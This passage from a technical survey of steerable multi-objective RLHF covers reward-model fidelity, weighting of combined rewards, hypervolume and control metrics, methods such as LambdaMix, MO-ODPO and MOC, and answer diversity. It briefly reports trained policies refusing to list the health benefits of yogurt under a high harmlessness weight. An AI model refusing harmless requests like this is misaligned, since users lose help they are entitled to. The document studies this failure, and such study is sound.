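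A reward model that prefers the right reply for the wrong reason can still do harm in training. In one example, a user has just given a terrible presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers a comforting reply over a clinical one, but only because the comforting reply has bullet points. A policy trained with this reward model may learn to write more bullet points instead of being kinder.

Lai and colleagues calculated a fidelity score, the share of response pairs on which a reward model gets both the choice and the rationale right. On HelpSteer3, fidelity had a correlation of 0.947 with the average quality of the resulting policies, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy, which counts only the choice. On two other benchmarks, the correlations were 0.924 and 0.963 for fidelity and 0.382 and 0.220 for label accuracy. The label accuracies on HelpSteer3 were all between 73% and 76%, and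 such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation.

Much of the gap between the two measures comes from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published HelpSteer3 scores give correlations of 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. The fidelity score usefully identified a reward model that label accuracy missed, but one case is not enough to establish how well it works in general. The fidelity score also depends on a single system, because Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference rationales and judged whether the reward models' rationales matched them.

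A benchmark is thus a reasonable way to exclude poor reward models before training. To choose among the rest, developers need to test them on their own policy's answers. These tests need to include checks for weaknesses that clean test pairs can miss, such as the sensitivity to typos and formatting that *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for. A short training run with each remaining candidate gives more direct evidence than any of these correlations.

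### Unequal spreads in a weighted sum

When a steered model combines several rewards, the spread of each one affects how much it counts. Suppose the policy explains or refuses equally often when a user asks about marketing tricks, and the reward models give these scores:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Refuses | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

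The user has asked for an equal balance, but explaining scores 3 points higher than refusing because the gap in helpfulness is four times as large as the gap in harmlessness. At β = 1, the optimal policy explains 95% of the time. Refusing has the higher sum only when the weight on helpfulness is below 0.2. In a test at eleven settings of this weight from 0 to 1, refusing would have the higher sum at two settings, explaining would have it at eight, and they would tie at one setting.

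A rough measure of a reward's effective weight is its share of the total weighted spread:

effective weight of helpfulness = w₁σ₁ / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the policy's answers, which are 4 and 1 in the example.

| Weight the user sets on helpfulness | Effective weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 |
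| 0.9 | 0.97 |

Standardizing the sum, as GRPO would do with a single combined reward, does not correct this. It turns 4.5 and 1.5 into 1 and −1, so explaining still scores higher. The developer has to standardize the rewards separately before adding them, as LambdaMix does. Explaining then gets 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, refusing gets the reverse, and the two tie under equal weights.

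Standardizing each reward within a group causes a different problem on prompts where one objective hardly matters. Two answers to a question about a soup recipe might have harmlessness scores of 3.00 and 3.02. After standardization, this trivial gap is as large as any gap in helpfulness, so at equal weights half the training signal comes from a difference that is probably noise. Rescaling over the whole dataset keeps the gap small, but it balances the rewards only on average, so one can still dominate on a particular prompt.

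The spreads also change during training and can differ between preference settings. Once a policy refuses nearly every unsafe request, its harmlessness scores on those requests barely vary, so the effective weight of harmlessness falls if the scales are fixed.

Even perfectly matched spreads leave the balanced settings at a disadvantage. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their weighted sum is

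√(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ρ)

The standard deviation of the combined reward is 1 when all the weight is on one of the two standardized rewards. At equal weights, it falls to 0.71 if the rewards are unrelated and 0.5 if they conflict with a correlation of −0.5. In the conflicting case, the variance is a quarter of its value at the extremes. Razin and colleagues' argument implies that the policy should learn more slowly at these settings, and the KL penalty also has more influence relative to the reward. A developer could standardize the sum again to restore its scale, but that would also amplify the noise.

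Rewards with the same range and weight can still have unequal effects. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and gave 0.5 points for each one it met. If the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one. In such cases, rewarding only responses that met both constraints could teach both faster. They attribute this to the responses that met only one constraint, which correspond to the mediocre answers in their theory.

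Unequal spread may also contribute. A constraint that the model meets half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one it meets 2% of the time has 0.14, so their effective weights are 0.78 and 0.22. But the initial success rate does not determine the outcome. In some other runs with very unequal starting rates, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial rewards, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

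Developers can check for these imbalances with scores they already collect during training. At each preference setting, they can record each reward's standard deviation across answers to the same prompt, before and after rescaling, and compare the effective weights with the ones the user set.

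## Trade-offs and control across preference settings

Testing a steered model at eleven preference settings gives eleven pairs of mean scores. A developer wants to learn from these pairs how good the available trade-offs are and whether the preference weights control them. Papers often summarize the pairs with a single number, the hypervolume, which mainly reflects the quality of the trade-offs and can be high even if changing the weights has no effect.

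### Hypervolume

One setting Pareto-dominates another if it is better on at least one objective and no worse on any other. The Pareto front consists of the settings that no other setting dominates. Suppose a steered model's (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores at three settings are (0.2, 0.9), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.2). Moving between any two of these settings improves one score and lowers the other, so all three are on the front.

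With two objectives, hypervolume is the area, measured from a reference point, of all score pairs that at least one setting equals or beats on both objectives. If the reference point is (0, 0), a setting that scores (0.2, 0.9) covers 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A second setting that scores (0.6, 0.6) adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a third that scores (0.9, 0.2) adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, for a total of 0.48. With three objectives, the hypervolume is a volume.

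A fixed model that ignores the weights and always scores (0.8, 0.7) covers an area of 0.56. It is better for a user who wants a balance, because it scores higher on both objectives than the steered model's (0.6, 0.6). But a user who needs 0.9 on either objective can get it only from the steered model.

### Reference points, scales and noise

Even as a measure of quality, hypervolume depends on choices that have nothing to do with the models:

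| Calculation | Steered model | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point (0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Reference point (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Reference point (−1, −1) | 3.28 | 3.06 |
| Square root of every score, reference point (0, 0) | 0.756 | 0.748 |

A distant reference point favors models with extreme settings. In this example, the steered model ranks higher once the reference point is below about −0.27 on both objectives. Taking square roots of the scores preserves their order, and so every dominance relation, but it also reverses the ranking of the two models.

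Only differences between rewards are meaningful, so rewards have no natural zero. Karouzos and Aletras add 9 to their helpfulness and harmlessness scores, divide by 18 and measure from 0, which is equivalent to using a reference point of −9 on both raw scores. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) set the reference point for each objective a tenth of the range below the lowest score across all the methods they compare.

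Under that rule, adding a third method can change which of the other two ranks higher. When only the steered and fixed models are compared, the reference point is 0.13 on both objectives, and the fixed model leads 0.38 to 0.26. Adding a poor method that scores (−0.3, −0.3) lowers the reference point to −0.42, and the steered model then leads 1.41 to 1.37.

Noise raises the hypervolume too. An extra setting can add area but never remove any, so random errors in the scores do not cancel out. Suppose each of the fixed model's measured scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, roughly the error for an accuracy of 80% measured on 300 questions. Its hypervolume will then average about 0.61 with eleven settings and about 0.64 with 101, instead of 0.56. The effect should be smaller in practice, because the settings are usually tested on the same prompts and so share some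 of the error. Still, methods should have the same number of test settings. Karouzos and Aletras test most methods at eleven settings, but their specialists at five and one merging method at 25.

### Measures of control

Karouzos and Aletras report three measures that are more informative about control. Span is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest mean scores across settings. A reversal is a drop in an objective's mean score when its weight increases from one setting to the next. The third measure is the number of non-dominated settings. A user who picks a dominated setting could have picked another that does better on one objective and no worse on the other.

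The table also includes a model that responds to the user's weights in reverse, so a higher weight on helpfulness makes its responses less helpful. The model's weighted score at each setting is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the corresponding user weight.

| | Steered model | Same model, weights reversed | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
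| Span on each objective | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Non-dominated score pairs | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Reversals, out of 4 steps | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average weighted score | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Lowest weighted score | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Hypervolume, span and the number of non-dominated pairs are the same whether the preference weights work correctly or backward. Reversals differ between the two cases, as does the average weighted score, which both papers report under different names. But the average weighted score also rises with general quality, so a fixed model that scored (0.85, 0.8) would do better on it than the steered model.

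Scores contain noise, so even a model whose outputs don't depend on the preference weights will show some span and some reversals. If the errors are independent, about half of the ten steps between eleven settings will be reversals on each objective, and about three of the eleven settings will be non-dominated by chance. The span will be about 3.2 times the standard error of a single score. Results are evidence of control only if they are clearly better than these values.

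A narrow span can also result from the objectives themselves. Lee and colleagues took pairs of answers from a model trained for neither objective and checked how often two reward models preferred the same one. The harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on only 26% of pairs, which leaves a policy much room to trade one objective for the other. A general-purpose reward model and a faithfulness model agreed on 44% of pairs of summaries, close to the 50% expected if they were unrelated. On that pair of objectives, the steered model gave nearly the same answers at every setting, and even the specialists covered only a narrow span. It is therefore better to compare a steered model's span with the specialists' span than with any absolute number.

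### Calibration and side effects

Span and reversals do not show whether the output moves by the amount the user asked for. One way to measure this calibration is to express each mean score as a position between the scores at the two extreme settings:

position(w) = (score at w − score at 0) / (score at 1 − score at 0)

If equal steps in the weight w should produce equal steps in the score, the position should equal w. At equal weights, the steered model's helpfulness is 0.6, which is a position of 0.57. A model whose helpfulness jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 at a weight of 0.5 has the same span and no reversals, but its position differs from w by 0.23 on average over eleven settings. This average difference is useless when the span is close to zero, because calculating the position requires dividing by the span.

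Equal steps are only one possible target, and the usual training objective does not aim for them. Suppose an explanation earns 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal earns the reverse, and the reference model picks each half the time. The KL-penalized optimum then behaves as follows:

| Weight on helpfulness | Explanations at β = 0.1 | Explanations at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 27% |
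| 0.4 | 12% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 55% |
| 1 | 99.995% | 73% |

With a weak penalty, scores change mostly between weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and very little elsewhere. With a strong penalty, they change almost evenly across the weights, but their span is less than half as wide. A developer who wants both a wide span and even steps has to convert the user's weights before passing them to the model, for example with a lookup table based on measured scores.

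Side effects are changes in attributes that nobody asked to change. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that when most of the weight was on factual consistency, most summaries from a baseline trained with reinforcement learning included a sentence beginning "The post is about". Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on the HH-RLHF dataset refused to list the health benefits of yogurt when the weight on harmlessness was high. The training reward model rewarded such refusals, although the question is harmless.

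To measure side effects, a developer can list in advance the attributes that should stay constant, such as factual accuracy or the refusal rate on harmless questions, and calculate each attribute's span across settings. The list must suit the objectives. For example, a refusal is usually shorter than an explanation, so some change in length is part of what the user requested.

### How LambdaMix trains

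LambdaMix adds its adapters, one per objective, to the frozen base model. For two objectives, the weight matrix of an adapted layer is

W(w) = W₀ + 16 × (w₁ × adapter₁ + w₂ × adapter₂)

where W₀ is the frozen matrix. Each training update uses one preference setting. The mixed model writes eight answers to each of eight prompts, and the reward functions score all 64 answers on both objectives. The algorithm standardizes each reward among the eight answers to the same prompt, adds the rewards with the same weights w, standardizes the sums over the whole batch and updates the adapters. Both adapters learn from both objectives, except at the extreme settings, where only one adapter is active.

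Training uses 32,000 answers over 500 updates and cycles through four target settings: the two extremes, equal weights and one random draw. Every run starts at equal weights, but the published formula quickly moves them toward the target. For a target of (1, 0), the weights are about 0.86 and 0.14 by update 15, and about 0.98 and 0.02 by update 30. Most of the eleven test settings therefore get little training of their own, and their scores depend on how well the mixture of adapters interpolates.

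Karouzos and Aletras tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the model answers 1,354 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related questions, helpfully and harmlessly. In the second, it solves 300 math problems while obeying two constraints, such as a 40-word limit. In the third, it rewrites 111 comments to reveal less about their writers while keeping the wording. The base models were Olmo 3 7B and three Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, but only the two largest models were tested on rewriting.

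### LambdaMix results

These are results for helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B:

| Method | Hypervolume | Span, helpfulness | Span, harmlessness | Non-dominated settings | Reversals (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 10 of 11 | 1, 0 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 5 of 11 | 3, 2 |
| HoE, routing between adapters | 0.760 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 2 of 11 | 5, 3 |
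| GRPO specialists | 0.740 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 4 of 5 | 0, 1 |
| DynamicRW, no user control | 0.732 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 | – |
| MOC | 0.710 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 2 of 11 | 6, 4 |
| PRISM | 0.696 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 3 of 11 | 7, 5 |
| Panacea | 0.691 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3 of 11 | 5, 5 |
| Base model | 0.685 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 | – |

Karouzos and Aletras adapted three other steering methods, MOC, PRISM and Panacea, to their own training setup. All three have a lower hypervolume than DynamicRW, which adjusts the reward weights automatically during training and produces a single policy that can't be steered. The three methods' reversals and non-dominated settings are close to what chance would give for a model unaffected by the reward weights.

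LambdaMix is far better on every measure of control, but its lead in hypervolume is mostly due to other factors. With a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness, it scores 5.50 for helpfulness and 8.62 for harmlessness. The highest baseline scores at any setting are 5.44 and 8.49, so this one LambdaMix setting beats every baseline setting on both. It gives a hypervolume of 0.789 by itself, which is higher than any baseline's, so LambdaMix would still lead if it were fixed at that setting and users had no choice.

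### The ablation

An ablation on the same model confirms that hypervolume and control can come apart. Karouzos and Aletras retrained LambdaMix with the adapter mixture, the reward weights or both fixed at equal weights, and then tested each version at the usual eleven mixtures:

| What varies during training | Hypervolume | Span, helpfulness | Span, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
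| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

The version trained with a fixed mixture and fixed reward weights keeps 94% of the hypervolume but only 6% of the helpfulness span. By hypervolume alone, it would rank second in both tables, even though its training included no variation in user preferences. Varying only the mixture or only the reward weights gives a lower hypervolume than varying neither, and no better control. When only the mixture varies, every mixture learns the same balance. When only the reward weights vary, a single mixture is trained toward conflicting balances. The adapters learn to respond to the weights only when both vary together.

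The version in the last row, with neither component varying, trains both adapters at equal weights, which is almost the same task as training a specialist at equal weights. Yet it covers about 0.1 more than the better of the two equal-weight specialists, which scored 5.04 and 7.75 and covers 0.726. Steering cannot explain the difference, but having two adapters instead of one may, as may the way they are initialized. LambdaMix's helpfulness span is also more than twice that of the GRPO specialists, each of which had 32,000 answers for a single setting. These specialists were probably far from the best that their objectives allow. The ablation is therefore better evidence for the method than the comparison with other systems, because it compares versions of the same system.

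### Other models and tasks

LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume on the helpfulness task with all three Qwen models. With Olmo, HoE led 0.784 to 0.763 and had wider spans. HoE also led with Olmo on the math task.

Control was clearest on the math task with Qwen3.6-27B. As the weight on correctness increased from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.3% and compliance with the constraints fell from 97.8% to 74.5%. Neither trend reversed across the eleven settings, all of which were non-dominated. HoE had a wider accuracy span, 77 points compared with 48, but its trade-offs were worse overall (lower hypervolume) because the extra range was at the low end.

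When Karouzos and Aletras stopped standardizing each reward separately, hypervolume rose but control worsened. In the same math test, hypervolume rose from 0.890 to 0.898, but the number of non-dominated settings fell from eleven to eight and the accuracy span shrank to 35 points. In the rewriting task on the same model, hypervolume rose from 0.446 to 0.455, but three reversals appeared. Standardization also limited control in the rewriting task, since five of the eleven settings gave identical scores and a user could move through nearly half of the range without changing the averages.

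Some differences in the rewriting results are also small. On Qwen3.5-9B, standard LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.386, compared with 0.395 for Panacea. Changing the weights altered the privacy score by the equivalent of 2 of the 111 comments for Panacea and 8 for LambdaMix.

### What mean scores conceal

On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's mean harmlessness never fell when the harmlessness weight increased. For the question about marketing tricks, however, harmlessness was 7.8 at a weight of 0, 5.8 at 0.5 and 10.6 at 1.

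A mean can hide such reversals. If a higher weight raises harmlessness by 2 points on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the rest, the mean rises by 0.8 and the developer records no reversal, but users get the opposite of what they requested on 40% of prompts. Developers can calculate the share of prompts with a reversal from scores the test already produces. The baseline for comparison is a model that ignores the weights but varies its wording, which should reverse on about 50% of the prompts whose scores change.

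### MO-ODPO

Gupta and colleagues compared MO-ODPO with other methods by plotting mean rewards at eleven preference settings. They trained two sizes of PaLM 2 on dialogue, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summarization, with rewards for quality and factual consistency. MO-ODPO's front dominated those of all the other steered models except ODPO soups, which averages the parameters of specialists trained with online DPO. The soups had the widest front and the highest score on each single objective, but their trade-offs between those extremes were worse because each specialist did poorly on the objective it was not trained for.

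After one epoch on the summarization task, MO-ODPO already had higher rewards than Rewards-in-Context, but its rewards varied little across preference settings. The differences grew with more training. A developer who stops training as soon as the rewards look good may therefore end up with a model that hardly responds to changes in the preference weights.

Control also depended on how training sampled the weights. Gupta and colleagues drew them from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. Values below 1 favor extreme weights, a value of 1 spreads the draws evenly, and values above 1 favor nearly equal weights. On dialogue, a low α produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summarization, a high α produced a policy that gave similar results at every setting. The best values were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summarization.

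A judge model supported the rankings at two settings, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in either order. MO-ODPO won a prompt only if its answer was better on one criterion and at least tied on the other (Pareto dominance). Its win rate was 3 to 15 percentage points higher than its rivals'. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted 0.002 per token from the reward, MO-ODPO still led but the curves moved much closer together, so part of its advantage came from longer answers. All the results come from single training runs.

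Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the wide fronts with Llama 2 7B. They tried several learning rates and values of α and β, but results for different preference settings stayed close together even after four epochs. They attribute this to using a smaller model and training only adapters. MO-ODPO samples two answers from the model and needs pairs in which each answer is better on a different objective. If the starting model rarely produces such pairs, the same answer usually wins whatever the preference weights are, and the policy gets little training signal to respond to them.

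### MOC

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds calibration into the training objective. Its method, MOC, puts the preference weights into the prompt and maximizes the weighted sum of the rewards. It also subtracts a penalty when the mean squared error between the policy's average rewards and the weights exceeds a threshold. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the target is an average reward of 0.7 on one objective and 0.3 on the other. The algorithm adjusts the balance between the weighted sum and the penalty as it trains.

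Using the preference weights as target rewards gives them a precise meaning, but it can work against quality. If the weights are (0.7, 0.3), a policy that scores (0.9, 0.8) has a mean squared error of 0.145, while one that scores (0.7, 0.3) has an error of 0, even though the first policy scores higher on both rewards. The targets also make sense only if the rewards and weights are on comparable scales.

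He and colleagues illustrate MOC with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. When they trained nine separate policies on weighted sums of the two objectives, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, one objective dominated the results. A single MOC policy produced results on the Pareto front and close to the requested proportions. On language tasks, they report that MOC gave better control and higher hypervolume than rewarded soups and Rewards-in-Context.

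The adapted version of MOC in the LambdaMix study did much worse. On Qwen3-4B it had the widest spans of the four rival steering methods on the helpfulness task, but its hypervolume was 0.527, below the untrained base model's 0.620. The low hypervolume could come from a penalty that pulls high scores down toward a target, or from the adaptation itself, since Karouzos and Aletras replaced MOC's usual estimate of how good each answer is with a comparison within groups. The result suggests that MOC's benefits may not carry over to a different training setup, but it doesn't show that the original results are wrong.

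### Can weighted sums reach every trade-off?

LambdaMix and MO-ODPO both train on a weighted sum of rewards. An old objection to weighted sums is that they miss parts of the Pareto front. Suppose the middle setting of the steered model scored (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.6, 0.6). It would still be on the front, because neither extreme dominates it. But its weighted sum would be 0.5 whatever the weights, while the better of the two extremes always has at least 0.55, so maximizing the weighted sum would never select it. The same is true of any point on the front that lies below the straight line between two others.

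Choosing at random between two policies can fill the dent in the front. Tossing a coin between policies that score (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2) gives (0.55, 0.55) on average, which dominates (0.5, 0.5). If such mixtures count as policies, then (0.5, 0.5) was never on the front and the weighted sum has missed nothing. Lee and colleagues accept this argument on the condition that every mixture of two available policies is also available, which they call an idealization for any single network. A language model already chooses its answers at random, so a mixture is an ordinary policy in principle. It is less certain whether one set of parameters can represent the mixture and whether training would find it.

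Both sides are right about the mathematics but disagree about what counts as a balanced result. With the coin toss, no single answer is balanced. At equal preference weights, a user who asks about marketing tricks gets either a refusal or an explanation without any caution. This may be acceptable to a company that cares about averages over many conversations, but not to a user with one question.

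The KL penalty makes the problem less severe. If the reference model writes the three kinds of answer equally often, the optimal policy at equal weights and β = 0.1 gives the (0.5, 0.5) answer 23% of the time. At β = 0.01, the share drops to 0.3%. MOC's penalty does not prevent the policy from choosing at random between the two extremes, because it applies to average rewards, and an average of (0.55, 0.55) is very close to the target of (0.5, 0.5). A developer who wants balanced answers could instead reward each answer by the lower of its two scores, which favors (0.5, 0.5) over both extremes.

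Even when the front has no dent, evenly spaced weights can produce very uneven results. In the original example, (0.6, 0.6) has the highest weighted sum only when the weight is between 0.43 and 0.57. Of eleven evenly spaced weights, one selects this point and the other ten select an extreme. A nearly straight front could therefore explain the fisherman's one-sided results.

At equal weights, a policy that balances two rewards in every answer can have the same mean scores as one that randomly favors one reward in each answer. The scores of individual answers show which is happening. If most are close to one extreme or the other, the policy is switching between them.

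### Averages over preference settings

Training usually samples a setting for each prompt or update and reports the average weighted return. Lee and colleagues prove that this average can prefer a policy that serves some settings badly. Suppose 90% of the sampled settings are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Easy settings | Hard settings | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.3 |
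| Policy B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

Moving from B to A raises the average return by 0.16, but users with hard settings lose 0.2. The proof shows only that such a trade-off is possible, but the experiments include a real case. Each method was trained five times with different random seeds. On summarization, Panacea had the highest average weighted return of the five methods, 0.670, but also the lowest return at its worst setting, −0.618. Bone Soups, a variant of parameter averaging, had almost the same average, 0.645, but scored −0.184 at its worst setting.

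The MAESTRO method changes how preference settings are sampled during training. Before each policy update, it draws eight settings from a Dirichlet distribution, scores the policy's answers, and shifts the distribution toward settings where the policy does badly. The policy then trains on settings from the shifted distribution. Sampling near equal weights was the best of three fixed distributions on one pair of objectives and the worst on another. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' findings and supports choosing the distribution during training.

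On BeaverTails, where the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's return at its worst preference setting was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best rival. On summarization, where the objectives hardly conflict, MAESTRO scored −0.28 at its worst setting, and three of the four rivals did better at theirs.

The lowest weighted score across settings doesn't measure control either. In the earlier example, it was 0.7 for the fixed model and 0.6 for the steered model. Lee and colleagues also report the gap between the best-served and worst-served settings, but warn that a policy can have a small gap because it ignores the weights.

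Adaptive sampling also makes the training curve harder to interpret. If the algorithm samples difficult settings more and more often, the average return can fall even while the policy improves at every setting. Testing every checkpoint at the same settings avoids this problem.

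## Diversity of the generated answers

Mean scores do not show whether a model writes ten different good answers to a prompt or repeats one good answer ten times. For a steered model, three kinds of variety need separate measurements:

- variety among repeated answers to one prompt at one preference setting
- variety across prompts, which is low if the model uses the same phrases whatever the question
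- variety across settings, which comes from changing the weights

Pooling samples across weight settings hides whether the answers vary with the weights or at random. Suppose a user asks two imaginary models for a short-story plot. Model A has one fixed plot for each of eleven weight settings, while model B ignores the weights and picks one of eleven plots at random.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
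| Different plots in a large pooled sample | 11 | 11 |
| Chance that two answers from the pool differ | 91% | 91% |
| Chance that two answers at the same setting differ | 0% | 91% |

If a user of model A leaves the weights at 0.7 and repeats the request, the model always returns the same plot. Neither the average weighted reward nor win rate measures variety, so maximizing the average weighted reward without a KL penalty does not prevent this repetition.

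Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the first two kinds separately. They measured per-input diversity by scoring 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and averaging the scores across prompts. For across-input diversity, they took one answer to each of the 500 prompts and scored them as a single set. A summarizer that starts every summary with "The post is about", as one of Gupta and colleagues' baselines often did, would score low on across-input diversity. A developer can calculate both measures at each setting of a steered model.

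### Measures and their failure cases

Distinct n-grams is the number of different runs of n words in a set of answers, divided by the total number of runs. Self-BLEU scores each answer's overlap with the others, using a formula from machine translation, and averages the results. Lower self-BLEU means more variety. Both measures depend on wording, as three invented sets of travel tips show:

| Three answers | Distinct word pairs | Different suggestions | Different usable suggestions |
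|---|---|---|---|
| "Visit Rome this spring", "You should see Rome", "Make Rome your destination" | 9 of 9 | 1 | 1 |
| "Visit Rome in spring", "Visit Oslo in spring", "Visit Cairo in spring" | 7 of 9 | 3 | 3 |
| "Lamp seven under quickly", "Blue of spoon Tuesday", "Nor radish climbs eleven" | 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

The set with three real suggestions has the lowest score, and the nonsense set ties for the highest. Self-BLEU does no better here. *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026) uses a version that counts runs of up to four words without smoothing. This version gives all three sets the maximum diversity because no two answers share a run of four words.

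The ratio of distinct n-grams to total n-grams also favors short answers. If a model draws words at random from 1,000 equally common ones, the number of distinct words is about 95% of the total in a 100-word sample, but only 63% in a 1,000-word sample. Kirk and colleagues use a version that adjusts for the number of distinct n-grams expected at each length. They still warn that most diversity measures depend on length, and that models trained with reinforcement learning tend to write longer answers.

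Embedding distance addresses the problem of paraphrases. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and the measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. Incoherent text can still score as diverse, because a nonsensical answer may have a vector far from all the others. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that a base model (one with no training after pretraining) had the highest diversity by embedding distance, even though very few of its programs would run.

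Counting semantic clusters comes closer to measuring the differences a user would notice. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing cluster, and the answer starts a new cluster if it matches none. The score is the number of clusters among ten answers.

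The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the 100 remaining pairs. Its errors narrow the range of cluster counts. If it misjudged 20% of comparisons at random, ten paraphrases of one answer would form about 2 clusters on average instead of 1, and ten different answers would form about 5.5 instead of 10. Some models score well above 5.5, so the classifier must misjudge fewer than 20% of comparisons between clearly different answers. Even so, small differences in cluster counts are weak evidence that models differ in diversity.

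### Counting only adequate answers

A cluster of answers adds to a user's choice only if it contains a usable answer. If a model's ten answers form eight clusters but only two contain a usable answer, it offers less choice than a model with three usable clusters. Shypula and colleagues call diversity among usable answers effective semantic diversity. In their programming tasks, a program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result on every test input, and two valid programs count as the same if all their outputs match. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of programs generated.

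They also use a pairwise version, which has its own failure case because it counts a valid program and a broken one as different. A model that writes the same valid program 32 times scores 0. If half of those programs were broken, the score would rise to 0.52, although the user would have no more choice and half as many working programs. For stories, they avoid this problem by multiplying the quality scores of the two answers.

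Zhang and colleagues combine quality and variety by imagining a user who looks at one answer and then asks for another with a probability of 80% each time. An answer earns its quality score, from 1 to 10, only if it belongs to a new cluster, and later answers count for less because fewer users reach them:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × sum over answers i of p^(i−1) × (quality of answer i if it is new, otherwise 0)

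With p = 0.8 and k = 10, a model that repeats one perfect answer scores 2.2, while a model that writes ten different answers of quality 3 scores 3.0. The right ranking depends on the user, so a developer can report the measure for several values of p, including p = 0, where it reduces to the quality of a single answer.

### Why reward training narrows the answers

The KL-penalized optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) before rescaling, so high-reward answers gain probability at the expense of the rest. Here is the effect on four plots:

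| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot A | 1.0 | 40% | 46% | 74% |
| Plot B | 1.0 | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| Plot C | 0.8 | 30% | 28% | 7% |
| Plot D | 0.5 | 20% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Chance that two answers differ | | 70% | 67% | 42% |
| Average number of different plots in ten answers | | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

At β = 0.1, plot C nearly disappears, although its reward is only 0.2 lower than the best plots' reward. A gap that small could easily be a reward model error, in which case the user would lose a good plot.

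*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that equally good answers keep their reference proportions whenever KL-penalized training converges. For example, if plots A and B have the same reward and the reference model makes A four times as likely as B, A remains four times as likely at any β. Training can still increase variety. If the reference model gives one useless reply 90% of the time and ten good replies 1% of the time each, training can move nearly all the probability to the ten good ones.

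Trained policies are often narrower than the formula predicts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that settle on a few answers even though others earn equal or nearly equal reward. One reason may be that, among answers with equal reward, the more probable ones get larger updates. In the simple policy from the section on reward models, the update for an answer is its probability times its advantage over the average reward. The average in the table is 0.84, so the first update is 0.064 for plot A and 0.016 for plot B. A's lead therefore grows at first, even though the rewards are equal. The KL penalty should eventually restore the 4 to 1 ratio, but training may stop first, and without the penalty nothing restores it.

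According to the formula, a larger β should also preserve more variety. But when Kirk and colleagues tried β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 on summarization, the higher values produced less per-input diversity and generally worse summaries. They leave the cause to further research, but their result means a developer cannot assume that raising β will restore variety.

### How much variety training removes

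In an early controlled comparison, Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning with β = 0.05. Reinforcement learning improved the summaries but greatly reduced the diversity of summaries of the same post, measured by distinct n-grams and embedding distance. A third measure, based on whether sentences from different answers contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Diversity across prompts fell less. Picking the best of 16 answers with the same reward model did not reduce across-prompt diversity on the first two measures, so using a reward model cannot by itself explain that drop. On general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because their measures suit short answers.

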